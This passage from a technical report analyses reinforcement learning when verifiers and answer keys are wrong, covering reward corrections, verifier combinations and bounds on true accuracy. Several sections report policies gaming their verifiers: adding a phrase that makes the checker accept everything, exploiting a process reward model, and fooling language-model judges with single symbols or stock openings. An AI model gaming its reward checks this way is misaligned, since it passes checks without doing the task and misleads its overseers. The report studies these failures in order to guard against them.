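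The result is still surprising, because a policy should rarely match a random number, so most of these keys should have been inactive. The few accidental matches may have supplied nearly all of the learning signal, since each would have had a large advantage and there were no true keys to counteract it. If so, inactive keys are harmless only when other prompts provide a better signal.

Accuracy fell more as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. Five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects rewards for known error rates, all failed to consistently recover the accuracy lost at 50%.

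Contamination may not explain the whole disagreement with Shao and colleagues. They reported results after 300 steps, while Zhu and Kang trained for about 600. In Zhu and Kang's run on wrong keys, accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined. At 64 problems per step, the first pass through the data ends almost exactly at step 200, so the decline began as training started to repeat the same wrong keys.

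### Errors in a real dataset

People's mistakes may differ from the errors a model makes most often, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Each item has a question and a reference query, and the verifier checks whether the policy's query returns the same result as the reference query. The researchers sampled 600 training items. One researcher proposed a correction where needed, another checked it, and a third settled any dispute. They corrected 372 items (62%).

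They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and, separately, on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals. This is stronger evidence of what developers should expect than the mathematics experiment, because the errors occurred naturally and accuracy fell in models from several families. But each model trained on the same few hundred items ten times, which probably made the errors more harmful than they would be in a single pass through a large dataset.

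The 62% is the share of items that are faulty, not the share of verdicts that are wrong. A faulty reference query can still return the right result on a particular database, and the verifier then grades correct answers properly. An ambiguous question may need repair even if its reference query is defensible.

The test set also needed correcting. An outside company had corrected 161 of its 498 items, and Zhu and Kang checked the corrected version before using it. On the original test, a policy that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes could have earned credit for repeating them, which would have made the damage from training look smaller. This is the same problem as when a test and its reference share errors, except that here the training and test sets share them.

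### Replacing keys during training

Yang and colleagues noticed that policies often begin to solve problems whose keys are wrong. In their experiment with half the keys wrong, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong keys, and only later lagged on those with wrong keys. The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from right keys carries over to problems with wrong ones.

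Online Label Refinement uses this early progress to repair the answer keys. In each pass through the data, the policy answers every problem eight times, and the software records the most common answer and its share of the eight. After about five passes, the software replaces a key with the current most common answer if that answer's share has been rising by more than 0.05 per pass and it is also the most common answer across all passes so far.

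They tested it on 800 mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were its own wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with repair | Active | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
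| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The average gain was 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones. When half the keys were wrong, more than 90% of the answers the software chose as keys were right. But when 90% of keys were wrong and active, training made the model worse, and the repair only returned it to its starting level.

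The gains look fragile. With half the keys wrong and active, the method scored 41.9% at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 35.5% without it. But it scored only 35.4% at 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075, so the high score could be luck. On two 8-billion-parameter models, the gains on the mathematics benchmarks were between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The method is also weakest against errors that the model finds plausible. If the keyed error is already the policy's most common answer, the software will "replace" the key with the same error. It could even overwrite a right key if the policy increasingly favours a popular misconception. Yang and colleagues' proof that right answers gain ground on mislabelled problems assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the keyed one. It also requires the share of wrong keys to stay below

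γ × G_c / (γ × G_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with right and wrong keys, and γ measures how much reinforcing a right answer to one problem helps with another. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

The active keys don't fully test this weakness. The software picked each wrong key from the answers the model was giving at the time, so the key could be a rare mistake and could change during training. A real key stays the same, and when it contains a common misconception, the model may have learned that misconception too.

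### When wrong keys add up

A prompt's own J may matter less than the effect of other prompts on it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) calculates how much each prompt contributes to the change in its own answers. With 64 to 128 prompts per update, that share was below 1%, and the other prompts accounted for the rest.

In one study, the policy's majority answer served as the answer key during training. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts. The combined update would still have improved accuracy on 82% of them, because what the policy learned from the other prompts outweighed the effect of the wrong keys.

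Whether this works depends on how the errors combine. If 64 wrong keys all push the weights in the same direction, the combined push is 64 times as strong as a single one. If they push in unrelated directions, most of their effects cancel, and the combined push is only about eight times as strong.

To separate the amount of error from its pattern, Wilson and colleagues flipped verdicts on the same answers in two ways, at random and by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table compares the direction of the expected update with its direction under true keys. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the true one.

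| Verdicts flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The random flips did not reverse the direction, but the same number of flips under a shared rule eventually did.

This helps reconcile the conflicting results. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment every key was wrong, so no right keys could outweigh the wrong ones. Small errors can also accumulate over repeated passes, which fits the decline after the first pass.

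True keys still had an advantage in Wilson and colleagues' training runs. After 20 steps, the policy trained on majority answers had a correct majority answer for 77.2% of the MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7% before training, compared with 84.5% for the policy trained on true keys. The direction of individual updates doesn't explain that gap. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and longer training might widen the difference. These runs used a single Qwen model, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements of update direction, which covered five models from two families.

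These measurements all come from mathematics, where a mistake in one problem usually has little to do with a mistake in the next. Wilson and colleagues expect majority answers to fail as keys where misconceptions are widespread, and the same should apply to keys written by people. If hundreds of medical keys were based on an outdated treatment guideline, for example, their errors would reinforce each other, and adding more such prompts would not cancel them out.

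## Correcting rewards and combining verifiers

The Rogan–Gladen formula turns a verifier's pass rate into an estimate of the policy's true accuracy. Applying the same arithmetic to each reward during training should in principle cancel the verifier's errors on average.

### Two corrections

Cai and colleagues model the verifier as a channel that flips the true reward with fixed probabilities. A correct answer then earns Se on average and a wrong one earns 1 − Sp. Subtracting 1 − Sp from every reward brings the average for wrong answers to 0 and the average for correct ones to J. Dividing by J raises the second average to 1:

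corrected reward = (reward − (1 − Sp)) / J

This is their backward correction. In the running example (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.8), an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 and a rejected answer gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0 for a wrong one. Individual rewards can still be wrong, and a weak verifier makes them very noisy. With Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.5, for example, the two possible rewards are +5 and −5.

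Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. The idea is to weight accepted and rejected answers so that the update has the right direction on average, even if its size is unknown. Weights of 1 − Se for accepted answers and −Se for rejected ones do this. Correct answers then average

Se × (1 − Se) − (1 − Se) × Se = 0

and wrong ones average

(1 − Sp)(1 − Se) − Sp × Se = −J

The update lowers the probability of wrong answers and, because probabilities sum to one, raises that of correct answers. Specificity affects how strongly it does this, but setting the weights doesn't require knowing the specificity.

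| | Accepted | Rejected | Average if correct | Average if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Backward correction | 1.14 | −0.29 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward correction | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Converting the share of rejections the model overturns into a false-negative rate also requires an assumption about how many accepted answers are correct.

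Gupta and Joshi report a test in which the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. The policy scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues also found the forward version more stable under heavy noise. The table suggests that this is because the forward correction's steps shrink along with J, while the backward correction keeps them at full size and magnifies the noise.

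### What normalisation cancels

The backward correction subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another. GRPO then subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the correction. In the first section's group, the 4 accepted answers out of 16 had advantages of +1.73. After the backward correction, the group's mean reward is 0.071 and its standard deviation is 0.619, so the accepted answers still get (1.143 − 0.071)/0.619 = +1.73. The forward weights differ from the raw rewards only by a constant, so GRPO cancels the forward correction too.

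Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying both corrections after the normalisation. But moving the correction can't give it a better direction when the error rates are constant. A yes-or-no verdict allows only two values, say a for accepted answers and b for rejected ones. Averaged over the verifier's errors, correct answers then beat wrong ones by

J × (a − b)

whatever a and b are. The difference between them sets the length of the expected update. Their overall level changes only how erratic the update is, because pushing equally on every sampled answer has no effect on average. The exception is a verifier known to have a negative J, where the backward correction reverses the sign of every advantage and training goes the right way again.

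This makes the difference between 31.2 and 20.4 hard to interpret. Errors that depend on format violate the assumption of constant error rates, so the theory doesn't predict how a correction will affect them. The correction seems to me more likely to have changed the step size or stability than to have improved the direction of the updates. Comparing it with uncorrected runs at several learning rates would help distinguish these explanations.

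### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) describes the cancellation problem and solves it by changing the divisor. The method applies the backward correction, then divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. To get this estimate, it subtracts the variance added by verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards and takes the square root. In the running example with a large group, the subtraction gives 0.509 − 0.269 = 0.24, which equals θ(1 − θ) for θ = 0.4. Correct and wrong answers then differ by 1/√0.24 = 2.04 on average, compared with 1.40 before, which matches the difference with a perfect verifier.

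For a single prompt, this amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1.46. The multiplier depends on how often the policy is right. With the same verifier, it is about 2.8 on a prompt with 5% accuracy and 2.2 on one with 95%. The method therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence over the shared weights, which changing the learning rate would not do. It also magnifies the noise on those prompts.

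They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Here the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. With no KL penalty, this is the same as raising the learning rate, and the Adam optimiser would undo much of it. With a KL penalty, it is the same as raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and shrinking the penalty by the same factor. That should close the gap in the earlier example, where the penalty stopped noisy training at 84% accuracy and clean training at 90%, but setting a weaker penalty by hand should close it too. The main results for GRPO and Dr. GRPO don't compare the correction with a weaker penalty.

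The experiments used small models, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B trained with GRPO. The first row uses exact verdicts flipped at the running example's error rates. Training on the unflipped verdicts reached 78.4%. In the other two rows, the verifier is a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and an answer is accepted if its score passes a threshold.

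| Verifier | No correction | Backward correction only | With the new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verdicts, flipped at random | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

According to El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, the first two columns are the same algorithm, apart from small constants in the code. The 3.7-point difference between them in the second row therefore mostly reflects chance variation between runs, although the paper takes the middle column as evidence that the backward correction alone does harm. This difference is also larger than any gain in the last column.

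The full correction beat no correction in all 25 of the main comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single result. The largest gain with a real verifier came with Dr. GRPO and the AceMath reward model, where Llama-3.2-1B rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the two gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. With artificial flips (Se = 0.8, Sp = 0.9), Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, 59.8% without it and 65.7% with clean rewards. On average the corrected update equals the clean one, so the five-point lead over clean rewards must come from the added randomness or from chance.

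To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems, about 1,500, and created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. These wrong answers may differ from the ones a model actually produces, so the estimates are open to spectrum bias. The bias does limited harm here because a moderate error in J only makes the steps somewhat too long or too short.

A correction can change the direction of learning if error rates differ between answers in the same group. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct whole numbers but only 45% of correct fractions, and never accepts a wrong answer. Raw rewards would push the policy away from fractions. Dividing each accepted answer's reward by the checker's acceptance rate for correct answers in that format gives 1.11 for whole numbers and 2.22 for fractions, so correct answers in both formats receive an average reward of 1. This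 correction requires trusted labels for every format that matters, and it can't help with a format that the checker never accepts. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts and left finer estimates to future work.

### Why corrections fail on wrong keys

When half the answer keys were wrong, the forward correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. The method also failed on the faulty database queries from BIRD, where policies trained with it on the original items scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected items, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points below for plain GRPO. On GPT-OSS-120B, the forward correction clearly worsened the result.

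This follows from the two-value argument. A correction based on the average J gives accepted answers a higher value than rejected ones on every prompt, including those with wrong keys, where J is zero or negative. The wrong keys therefore still push the policy the wrong way. Reversing that push would require knowing which keys are wrong, and with that knowledge one could fix or remove them instead.

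### Requiring both verdicts or accepting either

Adding a second verifier, unlike rescaling the first one's verdicts, brings in new information. Doctors often combine two tests in the same way. In series testing, a patient counts as positive only if both tests are positive, and in parallel testing one positive result is enough. For two verifiers with Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.8 and independent errors:

| Rule | Se | Sp | J | Wrong answers among 1,000 that earn a reward |
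|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 120 |
| Both must accept (series) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 24 |
| Either may accept (parallel) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 216 |

The last column assumes the running example's 600 wrong answers. The series rule's sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, and its false-positive rate is 0.2 × 0.2. The parallel rule rejects an answer only when both verifiers reject it, so it loses 1% of correct answers but accepts more wrong ones than either verifier alone.

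Whether combining verifiers raises J depends on the rule used and on which error is more common. For two equally accurate, independent verifiers, the series rule multiplies J by Se + (1 − Sp), which is above 1 when sensitivity is higher than specificity. The parallel rule multiplies J by Sp + (1 − Se), which is above 1 when specificity is higher. The series rule therefore suits lenient language-model judges, and the parallel rule suits strict rule-based checkers.

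The choice between the rules depends on the spread of the rewards as well as on J. Measured by J/σ, from the section on random errors, learning in the running example at θ = 0.4 is faster under the series rule (1.62, against 1.29 for the parallel rule). When the policy is almost always right, learning is about three times as fast under the parallel rule, because that rule rarely rejects a correct answer. But if the policy can exploit the verifiers, the parallel rule rewards it for fooling either one.

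Shared errors shrink the effect of both rules. If the verifiers' errors have a correlation of c among the wrong answers, the series rule's false-positive rate is

c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.04

and its false-negative rate moves back towards that of a single verifier in the same way.

| Correlation of errors | Series Se | Series Sp | Series J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
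| 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The middle values are the average error correlations that Kohli found among nine judges and that Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier models. At a correlation of 0.56, the second verifier removes only about a third of the first one's false acceptances, compared with four-fifths when errors are independent.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

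A common form of the parallel rule is to use a language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined 226,000 answers that such a checker had rejected, to see how many were correct. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the checker's false-negative rate.

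False rejections matter most on hard prompts. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every answer on 50% of prompts, while the language models rejected every answer on only 35%. On the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, because every answer in the group got the same reward.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks answers the checker rejects during training. Xu and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% on a set of problems whose answers are hard to verify. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding TinyV gained 2.6 to 2.8 points over the checker alone and made each training step take 6% longer, but TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported.

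Whether the arrangement helps could depend on that missing number. Suppose a checker has Se = 0.86 and Sp = 0.99, and the fallback model accepts 80% of the correct answers the checker rejects, but also 10% of the wrong ones. The combined Se is 0.97 and the combined Sp is 0.89, so J rises only from 0.85 to 0.86. Out of 1,000 answers to hard prompts, of which 50 are correct, the fallback would add about 6 correct answers and 94 wrong ones to those the checker accepts. The policy may also learn to exploit the fallback's errors, as it did with the one that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned.

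One way to limit the risk is to restrict when the second model is used. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer, only when the verifier has rejected every answer in the group. If at least one answer passes, training proceeds as in standard GRPO. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a small model exploited a process reward model that supplied the main reward, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. This kind of rule avoided that exploitation. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, instead combine the verifier's result with a reward model's continuous score, so that partly correct or unusual answers can earn some credit.

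### A second judge as a gate

A gate combines verifiers in series, so an answer that the first verifier accepts earns a reward only if a second one also accepts it. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford course project by Budianu and Bejar, tested a gate on an arithmetic game in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. Their training method, MaxRL, gives extra weight to successes on prompts where they are rare, which makes it especially vulnerable to false acceptances.

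The researchers took recorded answers, flipped 10% of the exact verdicts and calculated what share of the weight in each update would go to wrong answers. The share was 30.8% without a gate and 12.4% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge used for gating. This judge accepted 25.5% of wrong answers and rejected about 6% of correct ones. With a simulated judge that erred 10% of the time, the share fell to 4.0%.

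The test favours the gate because a language model can't share errors with a random flip. In a separate toy simulation, Budianu and Bejar varied how much the gate's errors overlapped with the first verifier's. Accuracy with the gate was 0.591 when the errors were independent and 0.455, the same as without the gate, when they were fully shared. When the first verifier made no errors, the gate lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.665 to 0.641, because it rejected some correct answers. Budianu and Bejar didn't train a language model with the gate.

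How well a gate blocks exploits depends mostly on whether the same trick fools both judges. Gupta and Joshi cite tests where answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Since a gated answer must pass both judges, pairing o1 with either of the other models would let through at most 6% of these answers, while pairing Llama with Qwen could let through as many as 66.8%.

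Training can also alternate between the two verifiers. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when an exact verifier was used on one step in ten. Preventing collapse required an exact verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. An expert panel in law or medicine could hardly grade that many answers.

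### Leaving disputed cases out

A developer can also train only on answers where the verifiers agree. The two independent verifiers above disagree on 264 of the 1,000 answers, 72 of which are correct. On the other 736, their shared verdict has a sensitivity of 324/328 = 0.99 and a specificity of 384/408 = 0.94. The remaining mistakes are those both verifiers make, and there would be more of them if the verifiers' errors were correlated.

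Cleaner labels don't necessarily improve training. If the 72 correct answers are mostly in unusual formats or use unfamiliar methods, the policy is never rewarded for them. Giving disputed answers half a reward keeps some of that information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that supports this softer approach. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its verifier accepted were correct, yet weighting votes by the verifier's verdicts beat unweighted majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding answers based on the same verdicts made results worse.

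Filters based on the policy's own confidence have a similar drawback. Budianu and Bejar dropped the least probable success and the most probable failure in each group as suspected errors. With 10% of verdicts flipped, this raised accuracy on the first attempt from 0.419 to 0.470. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 0.760 to 0.700, apparently because many of the discarded successes were correct but rare solutions. Each figure comes from a single run.

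Dropping whole prompts makes sense when disagreement suggests a wrong key or a badly posed question, because J on such a prompt may be zero or negative. If the verifiers are unreliable on a prompt but J is still positive, dropping the prompt discards a weak but useful signal. The filter will also miss many answer-key mistakes that the verifiers share. Dropping groups with identical verdicts doesn't help either. It removes wrong keys that the policy never matches, which were harmless, and keeps those it sometimes matches. Two methods that included this step were among those that failed in Zhu and Kang's tests.

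Dropping prompts on which verifiers disagree can also change what the policy learns and its measured accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that training on questions with easily verified answers led to poor results on questions that are hard to verify. Suppose a policy answers 70% of 800 routine prompts and 20% of 200 difficult prompts correctly, and the verifiers disagree on 10% of the routine prompts and 60% of the difficult ones. Dropping the disputed prompts leaves 720 routine and 80 difficult ones, which halves the share of difficult prompts from 20% to 10%. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the policy's measured accuracy rises from 60% to 65% before any training.

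## Bounding the true accuracy of a policy as training changes it

A developer who has corrected the rewards or added a second verifier still needs to know whether the policy is getting more accurate. The Rogan–Gladen formula and its bounds apply to a fixed policy. During training, the pass rate can keep rising while accuracy falls.

### Splitting the pass rate

For any policy and any verifier,

θ = R − m + f

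where m is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and f is the share that are right but rejected. In the running example this is 0.48 − 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.40. The equation assumes nothing about how the errors arise, so it holds at every step of training.

Since f can't be negative, θ is at least R − m. The pass rate R is easy to measure, so we only need an upper bound on m to get a lower bound on accuracy. If a policy passes 85% of the time and m is at most 0.10, the policy is right at least 75% of the time. Exploits raise m, as in the first section's example, where the policy adds a phrase that makes the verifier accept everything. There, R rises from 0.48 to 1 and m rises from 0.12 to 0.60.

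A team can find an upper bound on m by measuring it before training and calculating how much training could have raised it, or it can measure m again after training. The calculation needs no new labels, but it rarely gives a useful bound for long responses.

### Caps based on distance from the starting policy

Let m0 be the value of m before training. Suppose a team samples 3,000 answers from the starting policy, and experts find no wrong answers among those the verifier accepted. When a sample of n contains no cases of an error, the 95% upper limit on the error's frequency is about 3/n, so m0 is at most about 0.001. Only a very good verifier would pass this test, since m0 is 0.12 in the running example.

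The team also has to measure how far the policy has moved. For each answer the trained policy gives, the team divides the answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy. The average of this ratio is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The average of the ratio's natural logarithm is the KL divergence in nats. A χ² of 9 means the trained policy's answers are, on average, ten times as likely as they were before training.

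The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

m ≤ √(m0 × (1 + χ²))

With m0 = 0.001 and χ² = 9, m is at most √0.01 = 0.10.

For the KL version, sort all possible answers into two groups, those that are wrong but accepted and all the others. Merging answers into groups can't increase the KL divergence between two policies, so

m × ln(m/m0) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − m0)) ≤ KL

The terms m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m) are never below −ln 2, and the term containing ln(1 − m0) only adds to the left side. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

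m ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/m0)

With a KL of 2 nats and the same m0, m is at most 2.69/6.91 = 0.39.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives bounds of both kinds and shows that m, m0 and the divergence can all be averages over many prompts. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) prove that no cap based only on m0 and the divergence can be tighter than the one from the grouping argument. The simplified KL formula is only slightly looser here than the unsimplified inequality, which gives 0.386.

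The table compares these caps with two based on Pinsker's inequality, under which no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). All the caps use m0 = 0.001, and the last column assumes a pass rate of 0.85 after training.

| Distance | Method | Cap on m | Lower bound on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² = 9 | Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| KL = 2 | Two groups | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| KL = 2 | Refined Pinsker | 0.54 | 0.31 |
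| KL = 2 | Ordinary Pinsker | 1 | 0 |

The KL cap is weak because KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If a policy goes from giving a kind of answer one time in a thousand to giving it every time, KL is 6.9 nats but χ² is 999. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compares the two as limits on how far one update may move a policy, and finds that χ² penalises a move towards rare actions much more heavily. m0 would have to be about one in 12 billion to bring the KL cap down to 0.10 at a distance of 2 nats, and no audit could establish a rate that low.

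All these caps require the same mix of prompts, the same verifier and the same definition of "correct" before and after training.

### Why these caps are usually too loose

The formulas use the divergence over whole answers, which equals the expected sum of the divergences at every token (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). Small changes therefore add up over a long answer.

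In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after GRPO on competition mathematics. They generated answers with the untrained model but switched to the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average answer of 6,217 tokens. If training had only swapped the probabilities of two tokens at each of these positions, from 60% and 30% to 30% and 60%, each swap would add 0.21 nats, for a total of 52 nats per answer. Even a tenth of that distance would give a cap of 0.85.

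Other evidence that training changes a model little doesn't show that the caps are useful. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model's token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and a related model's at more than 98% after a more conservative method. But over thousands of tokens, changes at even the remaining 2% can add up to a distance of many nats from the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, but that distance is not necessarily small enough for a useful cap.

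Much of the distance may also be unrelated to errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model consistently opened its answers with "Alright". If a starting policy used an opening 1% of the time, always using it would add 4.6 nats to the distance. That harmless change alone would raise the KL cap to 0.77.

Switching to χ² doesn't help, because 1 + χ² is at least e^KL. When KL is 10 nats, χ² is above 22,000. It is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few answers whose probability has risen enormously can dominate the average.

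Training logs can make the distance look smaller than it is. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics problems. If 0.084 is the KL over whole answers, the formula caps m at 0.11 for an m0 of 0.001. If it is an average per token, the KL from the starting policy is about 17 nats for a 200-token answer, and the formula gives no cap. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model in its KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy, so the logged KL measures the distance from the latest copy, not from the policy on which experts measured m0.

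### Other published bounds

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, use Pinsker's inequality in a different way. They bound the expected true reward from below by

verifier reward − C × √(2ε)

where C is the largest possible size of the reward and ε is the KL divergence between the outcomes as the verifier reports them and the true outcomes. If the only outcomes are "correct" and "wrong", ε is 0.013 in the running example, and the bound is 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32. However, calculating ε required the true accuracy of 0.40, which is the unknown. The bound also says nothing about how training changes ε, so a value measured at the start can't be reused.

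Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the true reward and the reward used in training, measured on the starting policy. In this report's notation, with θ0 and R0 for the starting values, their bound is

(θ − θ0)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(R − R0)/σ_pass − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where σ_true and σ_pass are the standard deviations of correctness and of the verifier's rewards before training. The first term in the brackets is the gain in pass rate, and the second is a deduction for distance.

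In the running example, r is 0.69. Suppose training on a single prompt removes every answer that the verifier rejects. The pass rate rises to 1 with a χ² of 1.08, and the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.60. The true accuracy is 0.75, and the Cauchy–Schwarz cap would guarantee only 0.50. This is the most favourable case, because the policy moved no further than a pass rate of 1 requires. Once χ² exceeds about 2, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement in accuracy, even with a pass rate of 1.

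Penalizing distance from the starting policy can help even when the bound isn't useful. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger one as the truth. The true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), however, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy.

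*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that limiting KL may not protect true reward at all if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. That result relies on unbounded rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, a small enough KL keeps m close to m0.

### What typical training does

The caps describe the worst policy at a given distance, and typical training may do much less harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses a known result about the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty. On each prompt, this policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not change. If a policy starts with a pass rate of 0.10 on a prompt and an m of 0.001, removing all rejected answers raises m only to 0.01. The worst-case cap at that distance (χ² = 9) is ten times as high.

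Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because all prompts share one set of weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every question. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, it rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

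Because the model uses the same weights for every question, rejecting a wrong answer on one question makes the model less likely to give it on others, and accepting it makes the model more likely to. Li and colleagues therefore advise auditors to look for accepted mistakes that the model already makes on many prompts. In their experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The advice helps auditors decide what to fix first, but how often the model makes each mistake can change too much during training, in either direction, to bound its true accuracy.

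### Why calibration before training does not carry over

Instead of capping m, a team might measure Se and Sp before training and use them to correct every later pass rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) analyses this kind of correction for agents, models that carry out tasks through sequences of actions called trajectories. Even assuming that the judge treats identical trajectories identically, whichever agent produced them, correcting one agent's pass rate with error rates measured on others gives the same bias that Fiedler derived for two models. The paper explains that the error rates differ because agents produce different mixtures of trajectories, and the judge grades some kinds less accurately than others. A policy after training is in the same position as a new agent, so correcting its pass rate with the earlier Se and Sp can introduce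 the same bias.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of short correct answers but only 50% of long ones, and rejects 80% of wrong answers of any length. Training makes the policy more accurate and more verbose.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers that are short | 90% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| True accuracy | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate | 0.46 | 0.49 |
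| Accuracy corrected with the old error rates | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The correction misses most of a 30-point improvement, although the judge hasn't changed. If specificity had fallen instead, the correction would have overstated the policy's accuracy. Longer answers are a realistic change, since the average answer in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues doubled during training, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504.

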